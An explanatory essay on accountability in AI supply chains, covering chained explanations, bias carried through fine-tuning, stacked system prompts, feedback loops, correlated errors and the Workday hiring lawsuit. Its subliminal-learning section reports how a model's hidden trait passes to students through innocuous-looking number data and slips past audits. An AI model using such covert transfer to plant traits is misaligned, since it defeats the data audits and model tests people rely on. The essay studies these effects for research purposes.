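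A later paper, *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), covers language models that answer questions from documents fetched by a search program. It sets a lower limit on the worst-case error of any method for tracing such an answer back to its evidence. With five stages and an error of 0.10 at each, the limit is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 0.41. This limit applies to pipelines built to be as difficult as possible, and the error in real ones may be much lower. Still, the paper reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument, and it advises against relying on a single attribution score for more than three stages.

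### Passing credit back instead of slopes

The strongest evidence that companies can explain a chain of models together predates the theorem. *Explaining a series of models by propagating Shapley values* (Chen, Lundberg and Lee, 2022) simulates a bank whose model uses a fraud score and a credit score from two other companies. An ordinary explanation of the bank's model would show that the two scores were extremely important, but a borrower would learn very little from that.

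In this method, the bank first divides the credit for its decision among its own features and the two scores, as SHAP does. It then sends each score's share to the company that produced the score, which divides that share among its own features. Suppose the credit score accounts for −20 points of a borrower's result. The credit company finds that a missed payment explains three-quarters of the gap between her credit score and the comparison person's, and a short credit history explains the rest. It returns −15 for the payment and −5 for the history. The bank can pass these reasons on without seeing the credit company's model.

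The credits add up to the right total at every step, and for some kinds of model the companies can calculate them without random sampling. This removes much of the noise that Theorem 1 describes. Chen and colleagues tested the method by hiding the five of 22 features it ranked highest and measuring how the prediction changed. The method did about as well as the best methods that require access to the whole chain, and was several orders of magnitude faster.

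But the simulated chain had only two levels, so the test doesn't show what happens over five or ten. The method only approximates the true Shapley values, and Chen and colleagues suggest that exact methods or interpretable models, where feasible, may suit high-stakes decisions better. The method also requires all the companies to cooperate and use the same people for comparison.

The main reason given for declining a borrower can depend on whom she is compared with. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) compared simulated declined borrowers with two different selections of people who had passed. Switching between the selections changed the leading reason for 32% of the borrowers. Replacing the fitted model with the true one, while keeping the same comparison group, changed it for only about 7%. If a bank compares a borrower with its approved customers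 while the credit company compares her with the general public, the combined explanation may answer neither company's question, even if both calculated correctly.

### Testing the whole chain

The employer may not need its suppliers' explanations. The hiring product already sends every CV through the whole chain, so its maker can run a method such as LIME on the finished product, and errors in the suppliers' explanations won't affect the result.

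Hopkins and colleagues acknowledge this option but assume that companies would avoid it unless absolutely necessary, because the extra queries could raise costs by several orders of magnitude. That is fair if the company must explain every decision. Suppose one run costs two cents and an explanation needs 1,000 runs. Explaining 5,000 rejections would cost $100,000, but if only 50 applicants ask for a reason, explaining those would cost $1,000. Testing a specific suspicion takes far fewer runs, and checking one CV again after retyping it in a single column takes only one.

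Contracts can still hinder testing, since a supplier may limit the number of queries or replace its model between the decision and the test. Testing the whole chain also reveals less about where a problem started. If the retyped CV passes, the employer knows that the applicant was denied an interview because of the layout, but not which supplier's software was at fault.

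## How upstream choices change downstream products

An employer can retype a CV to test whether its layout caused a rejection, but it can't reverse a choice that a base-model company made during training. Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, so a downstream company can sometimes use its own data to replace what it doesn't want. But the original choice can still limit how good the finished product can be, and the company selling the product may not know about that choice.

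### Thousands of bird classifiers

Hopkins and colleagues tested this by having a classifier identify the type of bird in Waterbirds, a collection of pictures of land birds and water birds against backgrounds of land or water. In their version of the data, two-thirds of the birds over water were water birds, compared with half of those over land, so the background helped predict the type of bird. The background stood in for a trait like sex or race in hiring, which might correlate with the right answer but which the model shouldn't use.

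The researchers trained base models, then fine-tuned each one on other pictures from the same collection. At both stages, training minimised

classification error + α × unfairness

They varied α, the weight on unfairness, from 0 to 25.6, and measured unfairness in three ways:

- Demographic parity compares how often the model gives a positive answer (say, "water bird") for each background.
- Equalised false positive rates compare how often it gives that answer wrongly.
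- Equalised odds compare both the wrong positive answers and the right ones.

The experiments covered more than 10,000 models, using 20 random seeds for the base models and many combinations of settings. Stricter constraints on the base model made fine-tuned models less accurate at a given level of unfairness. The measure used upstream affected the results more than the one used in fine-tuning, and using the same measure at both stages brought no consistent benefit.

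A downstream company can undo the upstream constraint, but doing so may cost it something else. Hopkins and colleagues fine-tuned only the network's final layer, so the base model's internal features stayed fixed and only the weights on them changed. Suppose a base model for CVs has an internal feature that combines unbroken employment, c, with age, a. Men are more likely to have unbroken employment, so the base-model company penalises its effect, and training shrinks it to a tenth. A downstream company that considers unbroken employment essential can restore it with a larger weight:

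| | Internal feature | Downstream weight | Effect of c on the score | Effect of a on the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No upstream constraint | c + 0.1a | 1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Upstream constraint | 0.1c + 0.1a | 10 | 1 | 1 |

The company gets the effect of c back, but age now counts ten times as much. If it also wants to avoid age discrimination, it has to give up some accuracy. Theorem 2 in the paper expresses this conflict as

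C₅ × εᵥ ÷ εₚ ≤ size of the downstream weights ≤ C₆ × ηᵥ

Here εₚ is how strongly the base model's output depends on the attribute its maker wanted to neutralise, εᵥ is the same quantity for the fine-tuned model, and ηᵥ is how strongly the fine-tuned model's output depends on the attribute the downstream company cares about. Undoing a strict constraint makes εᵥ ÷ εₚ large, which requires large weights, and large weights increase ηᵥ.

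C₅ and C₆ vary with the models and the constraints, so the theorem doesn't predict how much accuracy a particular company would lose. A company that fine-tunes every layer could also change the internal features, which might reduce the conflict. Hopkins and colleagues stress that their results are not an argument against fairness constraints, since a base-model company that imposes none has also made a choice with downstream effects. In either case, the downstream company would notice only a poor trade-off between accuracy and fairness.

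### Whether bias survives fine-tuning

Fine-tuned image classifiers can inherit bias from the pretrained models they are built on. *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?* (2022) reports that biases tended to remain after fine-tuning, even when the new data did not contain them. In *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*, Wang and Russakovsky (2023) also found inherited bias, but they corrected it with relatively minor changes to the fine-tuning data, often with a negligible effect on performance. The two results are compatible, because data that lack a bias may do less to remove it than data chosen to counteract it. To choose such data, a company would have to know about the bias.

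*Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need* (2022) provides evidence that fine-tuning data affect discrimination by language models more than the base model does. In two classification tasks, reducing the base model's bias before fine-tuning did little to reduce discrimination afterwards, and biases in the fine-tuning data better explained the remaining disparities. But the base model still mattered, because simply changing how often words appeared together in the fine-tuning data didn't reduce discrimination when the model was pre-trained.

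Arzaghi, Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues (2025), in *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making*, got better results by changing the base model. They asked models questions such as who often has difficulty paying back a loan, with "women" and "men" as the answers. Llama 3.1 gave the stereotypical answers an average probability of 78%. Retraining it to balance the two answers lowered this to 53%. They did the same with two other models, then fine-tuned all three for tasks such as predicting whether a person earns more than $50,000.

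Treating the base model reduced the disparity between men and women in 23 of 27 comparisons, but some of the improvements were small. When Llama predicted whether people had jobs, the gap between the sexes in the rate of positive predictions fell only from 5.1 to 4.5 percentage points. On a set of German credit records, one measure of Llama's unfairness nearly doubled. A large reduction in a base model's measured bias may therefore change little in the finished product.

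In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) separated the effects of pretraining and fine-tuning by fine-tuning two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on both their own fine-tuning data and each other's. They used three random seeds and measured 32 cognitive biases, including the framing effect, in which a model prefers a treatment with a 90% survival rate to one with a 10% mortality rate.

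The models' biases resembled those of models with the same base more than those of models with the same fine-tuning data, which suggests that the fine-tuning data was not the main cause. On a standard score for how well a grouping fits, where 1 is a perfect fit and 0 means that the groups overlap, grouping the models by base scored 0.104 and grouping them by fine-tuning data scored 0.028. Both scores are low, so neither grouping separates the models cleanly. Itzhak and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuned versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other people had made.

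Instead of fine-tuning a model, many companies only write instructions for it, which leaves its weights unchanged. *Bias after Prompting* (Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues, 2025) tested four models on sentences in which a pronoun could refer to either of two people with different occupations. For each of 40 occupations, it compared how often a model chose the person with that occupation when the pronoun was "he" and when it was "she". The correlation between these differences before and after prompting was at least 0.94.

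A high correlation shows that the model kept its bias about the same jobs, but the bias can still weaken. For the largest model, Llama 3 70B, the average difference fell from 22% to 10% with a simple prompt. A recruiter using it might see less bias overall but still find it in the same occupations. Sivakumar and colleagues also tried prompts designed to remove bias, but none worked consistently across models, tasks and groups.

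These studies probably disagree partly because they measured different things. Fine-tuning data contain thousands of examples of the company's intended task, so they can easily dominate how the model performs it. But they may contain nothing relevant to a general habit such as the framing effect, which then stays the same. Even for the intended task, fine-tuning may change little. *Fine-Tuning Strategy, Not Just Data* (2026), an audit of models for job recommendations, compared gender bias across 28 professions before and after one kind of fine-tuning and found no statistically significant change.

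### Subliminal learning

A model can also pick up a preference from data that seem unrelated to that preference. Cloud and colleagues reported this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. They gave a teacher model a trait, such as a love of owls, and had it continue lists of random-looking numbers. They discarded every answer that contained anything but numbers and fine-tuned a student model on the rest. The student then tended to name owls as its favourite animal, although it had never seen the instruction to love them.

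Cloud and colleagues found the effect when the teacher and student came from the same base model, and their explanation depends on this. Suppose a model's preference for owls is 3w and its tendency to write the number 437 is 2w, where w is one of its weights. Training the teacher to prefer owls raises w by 0.1, so its preference for owls rises by 0.3 and its tendency to write 437 rises by 0.2. Training a student with the same base to imitate the teacher's numbers also raises the student's w by 0.1, so its preference for owls rises by 0.3 too. In an unrelated model, the weight that controls 437 might have no effect on the preference for owls.

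Later work confirms the effect but shows that its strength varies widely with the training method. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned student models on 25,800 number sequences from a teacher model with a preference for cats. When they updated all the student's weights, it named the cat as its favourite animal 3% of the time. When they used the smallest possible low-rank adapter, which leaves the base model's weights alone and adds a small set of trainable ones, it did so 87% of the time. Many companies use low-rank adapters because they make fine-tuning much cheaper.

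Penalising the student for moving far from the base model also increased the transfer. An engineer might add such a penalty to guard against unwanted changes, but here it would have the opposite effect.

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, had concluded that the effect existed only because of these adapters. In their experiments, the effect grew and then shrank as the adapter got larger, and it disappeared when they updated all the weights. Feng and colleagues found instead that the effect weakens steadily as the adapter gets larger if they chose the learning rate separately for each adapter, and that producing it by updating all the weights takes far more data.

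*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) also reports the effect without adapters, in the small model Pythia-160M. Calling the effect an "artifact" therefore seems too strong, but Nief and colleagues were right that it is fragile.

Tang and colleagues also tested how much the teacher and student need to have in common. They trained thousands of students with different settings and counted those whose preference for the teacher's animal exceeded that of every comparison student trained on an unbiased model's numbers:

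| Teacher and student | Students that exceeded every comparison student | Median rise in preference among them (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, training data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different designs (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 |

The effect can therefore occur without a shared base, but it is usually slight. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) attributes the difference to the parts of a trait's internal representation that are specific to one model. These parts affect what that model writes about unrelated subjects, but other models respond to them less reliably.

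A buyer of data would struggle to notice the signal by reading the lists, because part of the signal can be that some numbers come up slightly too often. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's sequences with random numbers that matched only how often each number appeared in the teacher's answers. These kept between 40% and 92% of the effect in Pythia and between 5% and 36% in OLMo models.

Testing the student model can also miss the trait. Many of Feng and colleagues' student models answered "Qwen", the model's own name, when asked for their favourite animal in one word, but mentioned the teacher's animal when asked for a short story. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) trained students on outputs from teachers that favoured particular cities, animals or colours. The students' preferences for related answers also rose, often by more than their preference for the teacher's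 favourite. An auditor who knew the teacher's favourite and tested only for that could therefore miss a larger change.

The extraction company in the hiring example might buy synthetic CVs from a supplier whose model was built on the same popular base model as its own. If the supplier's model had a preference about applicants, training on the CVs could pass that preference to the company's model, even if it appeared nowhere in the text. These experiments measured harmless preferences, mostly for animals, so they show that preferences can spread this way but not how often this affects decisions about people.

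### Instructions from several companies

Even if every model in the chain stays the same, companies can change how a model behaves with system prompts, which are written instructions it receives along with each user's message. In a hiring product, the base-model company might tell the model to be helpful and avoid offensive language. The product's maker might add instructions for assessing candidates, and the employer might add that it wants people who stay for years. The model processes all these instructions together with the applicant's CV.

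*Position is Power* (Neumann, Zafar and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual order of priority, in which the base-model company's instructions come first, then those of the company that deploys the model, then the user's. Each party typically sees only its own instructions, which is another case of the accountability horizon. Asking the model doesn't reliably reveal the rest, because some providers tell their models to keep the instructions secret. The employer may therefore not know that its sentence about loyalty conflicts with an earlier instruction to ignore career breaks.

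To measure whether the position of information matters, Neumann and colleagues told six models from 2024 that the user belonged to one of 50 groups, such as Christians, socialists or people with a chronic illness. They put this either in the system prompt or in the user's message and asked for a description of each of the 50 groups. A separate program scored how negative each description was. For each group described, the researchers took the difference between the highest and lowest scores across the different users, then averaged these ranges. The table gives the average range with the information in the system prompt minus the average range with it in the user's message:

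| Company | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o) | −0.003 | 0.127 |
| Google (Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B and Gemini 1.5 Pro) | 0.062 | 0.197 |
| Anthropic (Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | 0.227 | 0.335 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet said that centrists prop up economic inequality when the system prompt identified the user as a socialist, and that centrists lack courage when it identified the user as a nationalist. When the users identified themselves in their own messages instead, both got a similar, neutral description of centrists.

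But some of the difference may come from wording rather than position. The system prompt included an instruction to answer in a way that "stays true to the nature of this identity", while the user's message only stated the identity.

The researchers also asked the models to rank four cases in each of 40 scenarios, such as patients waiting for an organ transplant. The user's identity should not affect which patient goes first. For five of the six models, the rankings moved further from those given to an unidentified user when the identity was in the system prompt. In one example, Gemini 1.5 Pro swapped the second and third patients depending on where the statement that the user was Black appeared. The wording differed in this test too, and newer models may behave differently, but a hiring company has good reason to repeat the test on its own product.

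### The cascade

One company's work can change the effect of another's through retrained weights, synthetic data and stacked instructions. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, by Neumann and Singh, calls the combined result a "cascade". Components can add information, change how a model processes it, adapt it to a particular user, remove parts of it or reformat it. These operations can reinforce, weaken or cancel one another.

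The paper illustrates this with a chatbot that offers mental health support to a company's employees:

1. An employee writes, "I'm feeling overwhelmed."
2. A database adds the employee's recent messages about deadlines and working late at night.
3. An outside AI service reads all of this and classifies it as a mental health crisis.
4. The company's server receives a crisis plan and passes it to an open model, along with the relevant context.
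5. The model writes a therapeutic reply, and the system files a formal report about the employee.

The employee may only have had a bad afternoon, but the old messages made the first one seem more serious, and the classification led to a case file. Other components could have produced a different result. If the database had also retrieved a cheerful message about finishing the project, the remark might have seemed less serious. A rule requiring a nurse to confirm each crisis might have stopped the report.

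This example is illustrative. Neumann and Singh did not observe such a chatbot, measure how often one would make this mistake, or cite an employee it happened to. The example shows how components that each work roughly as their makers intended could together produce a fault, but not that such faults are common.

### Faults that separate tests miss

Suppose the maker of the crisis detector tested it on thousands of single messages and found few false alarms, while the maker of the database checked that it retrieved relevant messages. Both companies could have tested honestly and thoroughly, but neither gave the detector a mild complaint together with a month of late-night emails, which is what it receives in the finished product.

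Nief and colleagues measured a real fault of this kind. They fine-tuned students on numbers from a teacher obsessed with wolves, using one of two system prompts. One told the student that it was Qwen, created by Alibaba Cloud, and the other that it was ChatGPT, created by OpenAI. Then they tested each student with both prompts. Before fine-tuning, the model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers about animals. With one size of adapter, the results afterwards were:

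| System prompt during fine-tuning | Answers mentioning wolves when tested with the Qwen prompt | Answers mentioning wolves when tested with the ChatGPT prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 20.8% | 18.8% |
| ChatGPT | 0.9% | 97.9% |

A supplier who fine-tuned the model with the ChatGPT prompt but tested it with the Qwen prompt would conclude that it almost never mentions wolves. A customer who used the ChatGPT prompt would get wolves in nearly every answer. Neither prompt mentions an animal, so inspecting the prompts wouldn't reveal the problem. It appears only when this model is used with the ChatGPT prompt, and the two may come from different companies.

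The other results follow the same pattern. Whether a student model picks up a preference from a set of numbers depends on its base model, so nobody can tell that the numbers are safe by examining them alone. The Waterbirds base models met their own fairness targets, and the drawback appeared only when someone fine-tuned them for an additional goal.

Testing the finished product avoids this problem if the testers try the right inputs. But to find a fault's cause, someone still has to change the components in combination, as Itzhak and colleagues did when they swapped two base models and two sets of fine-tuning data. That gave them four combinations to compare, while a product with eight components and two versions of each has 256. The companies that could supply the alternative versions may not know the product exists.

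## How harms can grow without showing up in the figures

A fault that appears only in a finished product should affect the product's results, but a harm can grow a great deal without much changing the figures that organisations usually check. Those figures measure a system's average performance against a target its makers chose, within one organisation at a time.

### Reproduced, amplified and unseen harms

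Suppose managers gave good ratings to 55% of past employees who had never taken a career break and to 45% of those who had. If a hiring product then offers interviews to 55% and 45% of the two groups, it reproduces the gap. If it offers them to 65% and 35%, it amplifies the gap. And if nobody records who has had a break, the gap is unseen, whatever its size. A simple measure of amplification is

amplification = gap between groups in the outcomes ÷ gap between the same groups in the data

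This gives 10 ÷ 10 = 1 when the product reproduces the gap, and 30 ÷ 10 = 3 when it offers interviews to 65% of one group and 35% of the other. A value below 1 means the product narrows the gap.

Even an accurate model can amplify a gap. Suppose a model uses only one fact about applicants, whether they have had a career break. It correctly predicts a 55% chance of a good rating for people without a break and 45% for people with one, and the employer interviews anyone whose chance is at least 50%. Everyone without a break gets an interview and nobody with a break does, so a 10-point gap in the chance of a good rating becomes a 100-point gap in interview rates, an amplification of 10. Real models use more information about each applicant, which usually makes the effect smaller, but any cut-off can turn a slight difference in scores into a large difference in decisions.

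The measure treats the data as the baseline, so if the managers marked people down unfairly for career breaks, a value of 1 means the product passes on all that unfairness. The measure also leaves out how many people the product affects, and subtracting percentages can mislead. If rejection rates in two groups fall from 20% and 10% to 4% and 1%, the gap shrinks from 10 percentage points to 3, but the first group goes from twice as likely to be rejected as the second to four times as likely.

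US employment regulators use a ratio instead. *The Long Road to Fairer Algorithms* (Kusner and Loftus, 2020) describes their 80% rule, under which every group's acceptance rate should be at least 80% of the highest group's rate. The reproduced gap passes this test, since 45 is 82% of 55. The amplified gap fails, since 35 is 54% of 65.

### Averages

Suppose 2% of applicants send two-column CVs, and an update to the text-extraction tool raises the share of them that an employer wrongly rejects from 5% to 25%. For every 10,000 applicants, the numbers are:

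| Applicants | Wrongly rejected before the update | Wrongly rejected after it |
|---|---|---|
| 200 with two-column CVs | 10 | 50 |
| 9,800 with other CVs | 490 | 490 |
| All 10,000 | 500 (5.0%) | 540 (5.4%) |

Five times as many people with two-column CVs lose an interview, but the overall error rate rises by 0.4 percentage points. If the update also lowered the error rate for everyone else from 5% to 4.5%, the total number of errors would fall to 491, and the company could truthfully report an improvement.

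A test on 1,000 applicants probably wouldn't reveal the rise, because chance alone typically moves the overall rate by about 0.7 points. But about 20 of the 1,000 would have two-column CVs, and a tester who looked at those separately would expect five errors instead of one. If the error rate for those CVs hadn't changed, five or more errors would turn up in only about 0.3% of such tests.

The supply chain does more to hide this harm than the model's opacity does. A tester can sort results by page layout without understanding the model, but an employer that doesn't know its product contains an extraction tool, or that the tool has changed, has no particular reason to do so.

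Sorting by group also requires a record of who belongs to which group, and companies often delete facts such as ethnicity to avoid discrimination. Proxies for those facts can preserve the gap anyway, so deleting them may only stop the company from measuring it. DeDeo (2016) points out in *Wrong side of the tracks* that decision makers sometimes need to know a person's group to be fair.

### A health-care algorithm that predicted costs

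Many US hospitals run programmes that give patients with complex illnesses extra appointments and more attention from nurses. Places are expensive, so hospitals use commercial algorithms to choose the patients. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people a year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied one of the most widely used tools, using data on 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015.

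The algorithm used a year of insurance claims to predict how much a patient's care would cost in the following year. It did not use race. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile of risk for the programme and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th. Obermeyer and colleagues compared Black and White patients with the same risk scores:

| Measure | Black patients | White patients |
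|---|---|---|
| Average cost in the following year, at the median score | $5,147 | $4,995 |
| Average cost in the following year, in the top 5% of scores | $35,541 | $34,059 |
| Chronic illnesses, at the 97th percentile | 4.8 | 3.8 |

Anyone who checked the predictions against costs would have found them about equally accurate for Black and white patients. But at the point where enrolment became automatic, Black patients had 26.3% more chronic illnesses than white patients. They also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, anaemia and kidney failure.

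Hospitals and insurers spent an average of $1,801 less per year on a Black patient than on a White patient with the same number of chronic illnesses. Everyone in the study had insurance, but a lack of transport, the demands of work or childcare, and distrust of doctors can still keep people from getting treatment. Obermeyer and colleagues also cite evidence that doctors perceive Black patients' pain differently. An algorithm that predicts costs accurately will therefore underestimate the needs of people who get less care.

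To estimate the effect on the programme, the researchers replaced healthier White patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients just below it until the patients being swapped were equally ill. This raised the Black share of automatically identified patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. The often-quoted 46.5% is more an upper limit than a forecast, because the swaps were based on illnesses that patients turned out to have, information that isn't available when an algorithm makes its predictions.

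The researchers got a more realistic estimate by training three new algorithms that differed only in the label they predicted. The table describes the patients whom each one placed in the top 3%:

| Label | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
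| Number of active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

All three labels are defensible, and the algorithms' predictions were highly correlated. A hospital comparing their overall accuracy would have seen modest differences, but the choice of label nearly doubled the number of Black patients in the group.

Doctors made the final decisions for most patients and could have corrected the error, but they hardly did. Black patients made up 19.2% of those enrolled, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that picked people at random within each band of scores. A difference that small could easily be chance. Picking the patients with the worst predicted health within each band would have raised the share to 26.9%.

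By the amplification measure, the algorithm reproduced an existing gap in spending almost exactly. It carried a gap in past care into decisions about future care, and Kusner and Loftus cite the case as evidence that machine learning can "maintain and amplify inequity". But the study can't show that the gap grew, because it doesn't compare the algorithm with how the hospital would have chosen patients without one.

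The harm came from training the algorithm to predict costs, not from its opacity. A formula with only three weights would have had the same fault if it had been trained on the same label. The label was no secret, since the Society of Actuaries had judged ten widely used algorithms, including this one, by how well they predicted costs.

Secrecy probably helped the harm last. Obermeyer and colleagues point out that makers rarely let independent researchers see an algorithm's training data and objective, so outsiders can document a disparity but have to guess at its cause. The published study named neither the product nor its developer, as Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm* notes, so patients couldn't tell from it whether the algorithm had scored them. But the maker had everything it needed to find the fault. When the researchers contacted the company,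 it repeated the analysis on nearly 3.7 million patients and confirmed the result. At the same scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. Changing what the algorithm predicted from cost to a mixture of health and cost reduced this to 7,758, or by 84%. The fault could be found and fixed without interpreting the model, once someone thought to compare its scores with illness instead of cost.

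### Decisions that produce their own evidence

The hospital's costs came from outside the algorithm, but in a feedback loop, a system's decisions affect the data that people later use to train or test it. The standard example is predictive policing, in which software uses crime records to suggest where to send patrols.

Suppose two districts, North and South, have the same amount of crime. Police used to patrol North more heavily, so the records show 60 crimes there and 40 in South. The city has ten patrols, and each records two crimes a week in either district. The city can divide the patrols in proportion to the records or send them all to the district with more recorded crime.

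| Time | North's share of recorded crime if the city divides the patrols | North's share if it sends them all to the top district |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 60% | 60% |
| After 5 weeks | 60% | 80% |
| After 15 weeks | 60% | 90% |

If the city divides the patrols, the six in North record 12 crimes a week and the four in South record 8, so the existing gap in the records never closes. If it sends them all to North, a 20-point gap in the records becomes a 100-point gap in patrols, an amplification of 5, and North's share of recorded crime then rises towards 100%. The software's own results would look excellent, since every newly recorded crime happened where it predicted.

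Dividing each district's crimes by its number of patrols would reveal the error, because a patrol finds two crimes a week in either district. But this works only if the city sends some patrols to both, since it learns nothing about South when all ten are in North.

Kristian Lum and William Isaac tested this kind of loop on real records in their 2016 article *To predict and serve?*. They ran the published algorithm of PredPol, a commercial product, on drug crimes recorded by police in Oakland, California. It would have sent officers mainly to poorer neighbourhoods with many Black or Hispanic residents, though a national health survey suggested that drug use was spread far more evenly. When they simulated extra recorded crimes in the places that police visited, the algorithm's estimates of crime there rose. Ensign and colleagues proved in their 2018 paper *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive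 Policing* that a simplified version of this system keeps sending police back to the same area regardless of the true crime rate. In their model, adding crimes reported by residents weakens the loop but doesn't remove it.

Evidence from actual policing is thinner and less alarming. In a randomised trial in Los Angeles, published in 2018, Brantingham, Valasek and Mohler found no significant difference in the ethnic make-up of arrests between patrols guided by an algorithm and patrols guided by human analysts. Two of the three had co-founded PredPol. The analysts also worked from police records, so their decisions may have created a similar loop. The loop is well established in mathematics and simulation, but nobody seems to have measured how much it adds to unequal policing in a real city.

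Such a loop doesn't require opacity either. Lum and Isaac could test PredPol's algorithm because its makers had published it, and the fault lay in how police collected the records. In a supply chain, however, the loop may extend beyond an organisation's accountability horizon. If a city buys risk scores from a company that buys crime data from a broker, the city might not know that the data came from its own patrols. Hopkins and colleagues warn that when such interactions are hidden, components that look harmless alone may "disproportionately amplify harms when combined".

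### The same mistake at every employer

Harm can also spread without changing any employer's figures. Suppose ten employers each wrongly reject 20% of qualified applicants, and every qualified applicant applies to all ten.

| Arrangement | Qualified applicants each employer rejects | Qualified applicants all ten reject |
|---|---|---|
| Ten independent screens | 20% | 0.00001% |
| Separate screens that share one extraction tool | 20% | 5% |
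| One identical screen | 20% | 20% |

If the ten employers screen independently, the chance that all of them wrongly reject a qualified applicant is 0.2 to the tenth power, or about one in ten million. If they all use one identical screen, a fifth of qualified applicants can't get an interview with any of them. The middle row assumes that the shared tool misreads 5% of CVs, that all ten employers reject those applicants, and that the employers' other errors are independent. A shared tool that causes only a quarter of each employer's wrongful rejections can therefore cause nearly all the cases in which all ten reject a qualified applicant.

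The average applicant gets two wrongful rejections in every row, so the total number of mistakes stays the same, but the harm to the people who get all of them grows. The amplification measure doesn't capture this either if each employer calculates it separately, because the gap between groups could be the same at every employer in all three cases. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* lists this "homogenization" among the harms that AI supply chains introduce.

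*Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani and colleagues, 2022) proposed measuring how often systems fail the same people by dividing the share of people whom every system fails by the share expected if the systems' errors were independent. Sharing training data reliably increased this ratio, while the results for sharing a base model were more mixed. *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups and colleagues, 2023) examined commercial systems for text, speech and images, and found that some people got wrong results from every system available. When one system improved, the benefit went mostly to people whom another system already served correctly.

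Large language models show the same pattern. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On questions with four options, two models picking wrong answers at random would agree a third of the time. Models from the same company or with the same design had more errors in common, but the larger and more accurate models made highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies. The comparison included a CV-screening task, so an employer that switches to another leading model to avoid its competitors' mistakes may avoid fewer of them than it hopes.

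Human recruiters' mistakes may also be linked, because ten recruiters may share the same prejudices or all dislike career breaks, so one in ten million is far too low a baseline for human hiring. Toups and colleagues compared models with human experts at diagnosing skin conditions. Both were less accurate for some racial groups, but looking at failures across all the models revealed further racial disparities that did not appear among the humans.

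Shared models cause the exclusion here, and opacity makes it hard to notice. No employer has a reason to collect the other nine's decisions, and the applicant knows about all ten rejections but not that the employers share a supplier.

### *Mobley v. Workday*

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued Workday in California in February 2023. Workday sells recruitment software with optional AI features that compare a CV with a job posting or suggest past applicants to recruiters. Mobley says he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies using Workday's AI tools and was rejected every time, sometimes within hours, according to Columbus' BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026), citing Reuters. The plaintiffs also allege that Workday trains its AI on data about employers' existing workforces and so may reproduce old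 biases. Workday denies this and says its tools assess qualifications, while employers decide whom to reject.

The court has settled several questions about who may sue, but not whether anyone suffered discrimination:

| Question | What the court has decided | What is still in dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Can applicants sue the software company and not just the employer? | Yes. In 2024 the judge let Mobley argue that Workday acted as the employers' agent | Whether it did so for any particular job |
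| Did Workday intend to discriminate? | The judge rejected this claim | Nothing at present |
| Can applicants bring age claims based on a tool's unequal effects? | Yes. In July 2026 the judge refused to allow an immediate appeal | Whether the tools had such effects |
| Can applicants sue as a group? | Provisionally, for age claims, since May 2025 | Whether that group should continue, and whether to allow others for race, sex, age and disability |
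| Did Workday's tools put older, Black, female or disabled applicants at a disadvantage? | Nothing | The whole question |

In the 2024 ruling, which HR Dive quotes, the court reasoned that Workday's software is "participating in the decision-making process" rather than simply applying the employers' criteria. The court was deciding whether the claim could proceed, not whether it was true. The ruling on the group was also provisional. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* explains that the ruling allowed Mobley to notify other applicants and that Workday could challenge the group after the two sides had exchanged evidence. More than 15,000 people have joined.

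Workday made that challenge on November 10, 2026. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises its filings. The company argues there is "no evidence" that its AI features scored the overwhelming majority of those 15,000 people. It says two companies built the three disputed features using different data, and that each employer switches them on and configures them. If so, the software is not one identical screen. Workday also says the plaintiffs report the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that hadn't.

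That last argument seems to compare only the kinds of outcome that people describe. It would be strong if it compared rejection rates. Mobley's 100 rejections are weak evidence in the other direction. The plaintiffs cite testimony that people submitted more than 356 million applications through Workday's software in 2024 and that employers made more than 27 million offers, or about one offer for every 13 applications. Somebody with those odds every time would have about a 1 in 2,700 chance of being rejected 100 times in a row. But somebody with a 2% chance per application, perhaps because the jobs are very competitive, would have a 13% chance of the same result. Neither side's figure can show whether a shared tool made a difference.

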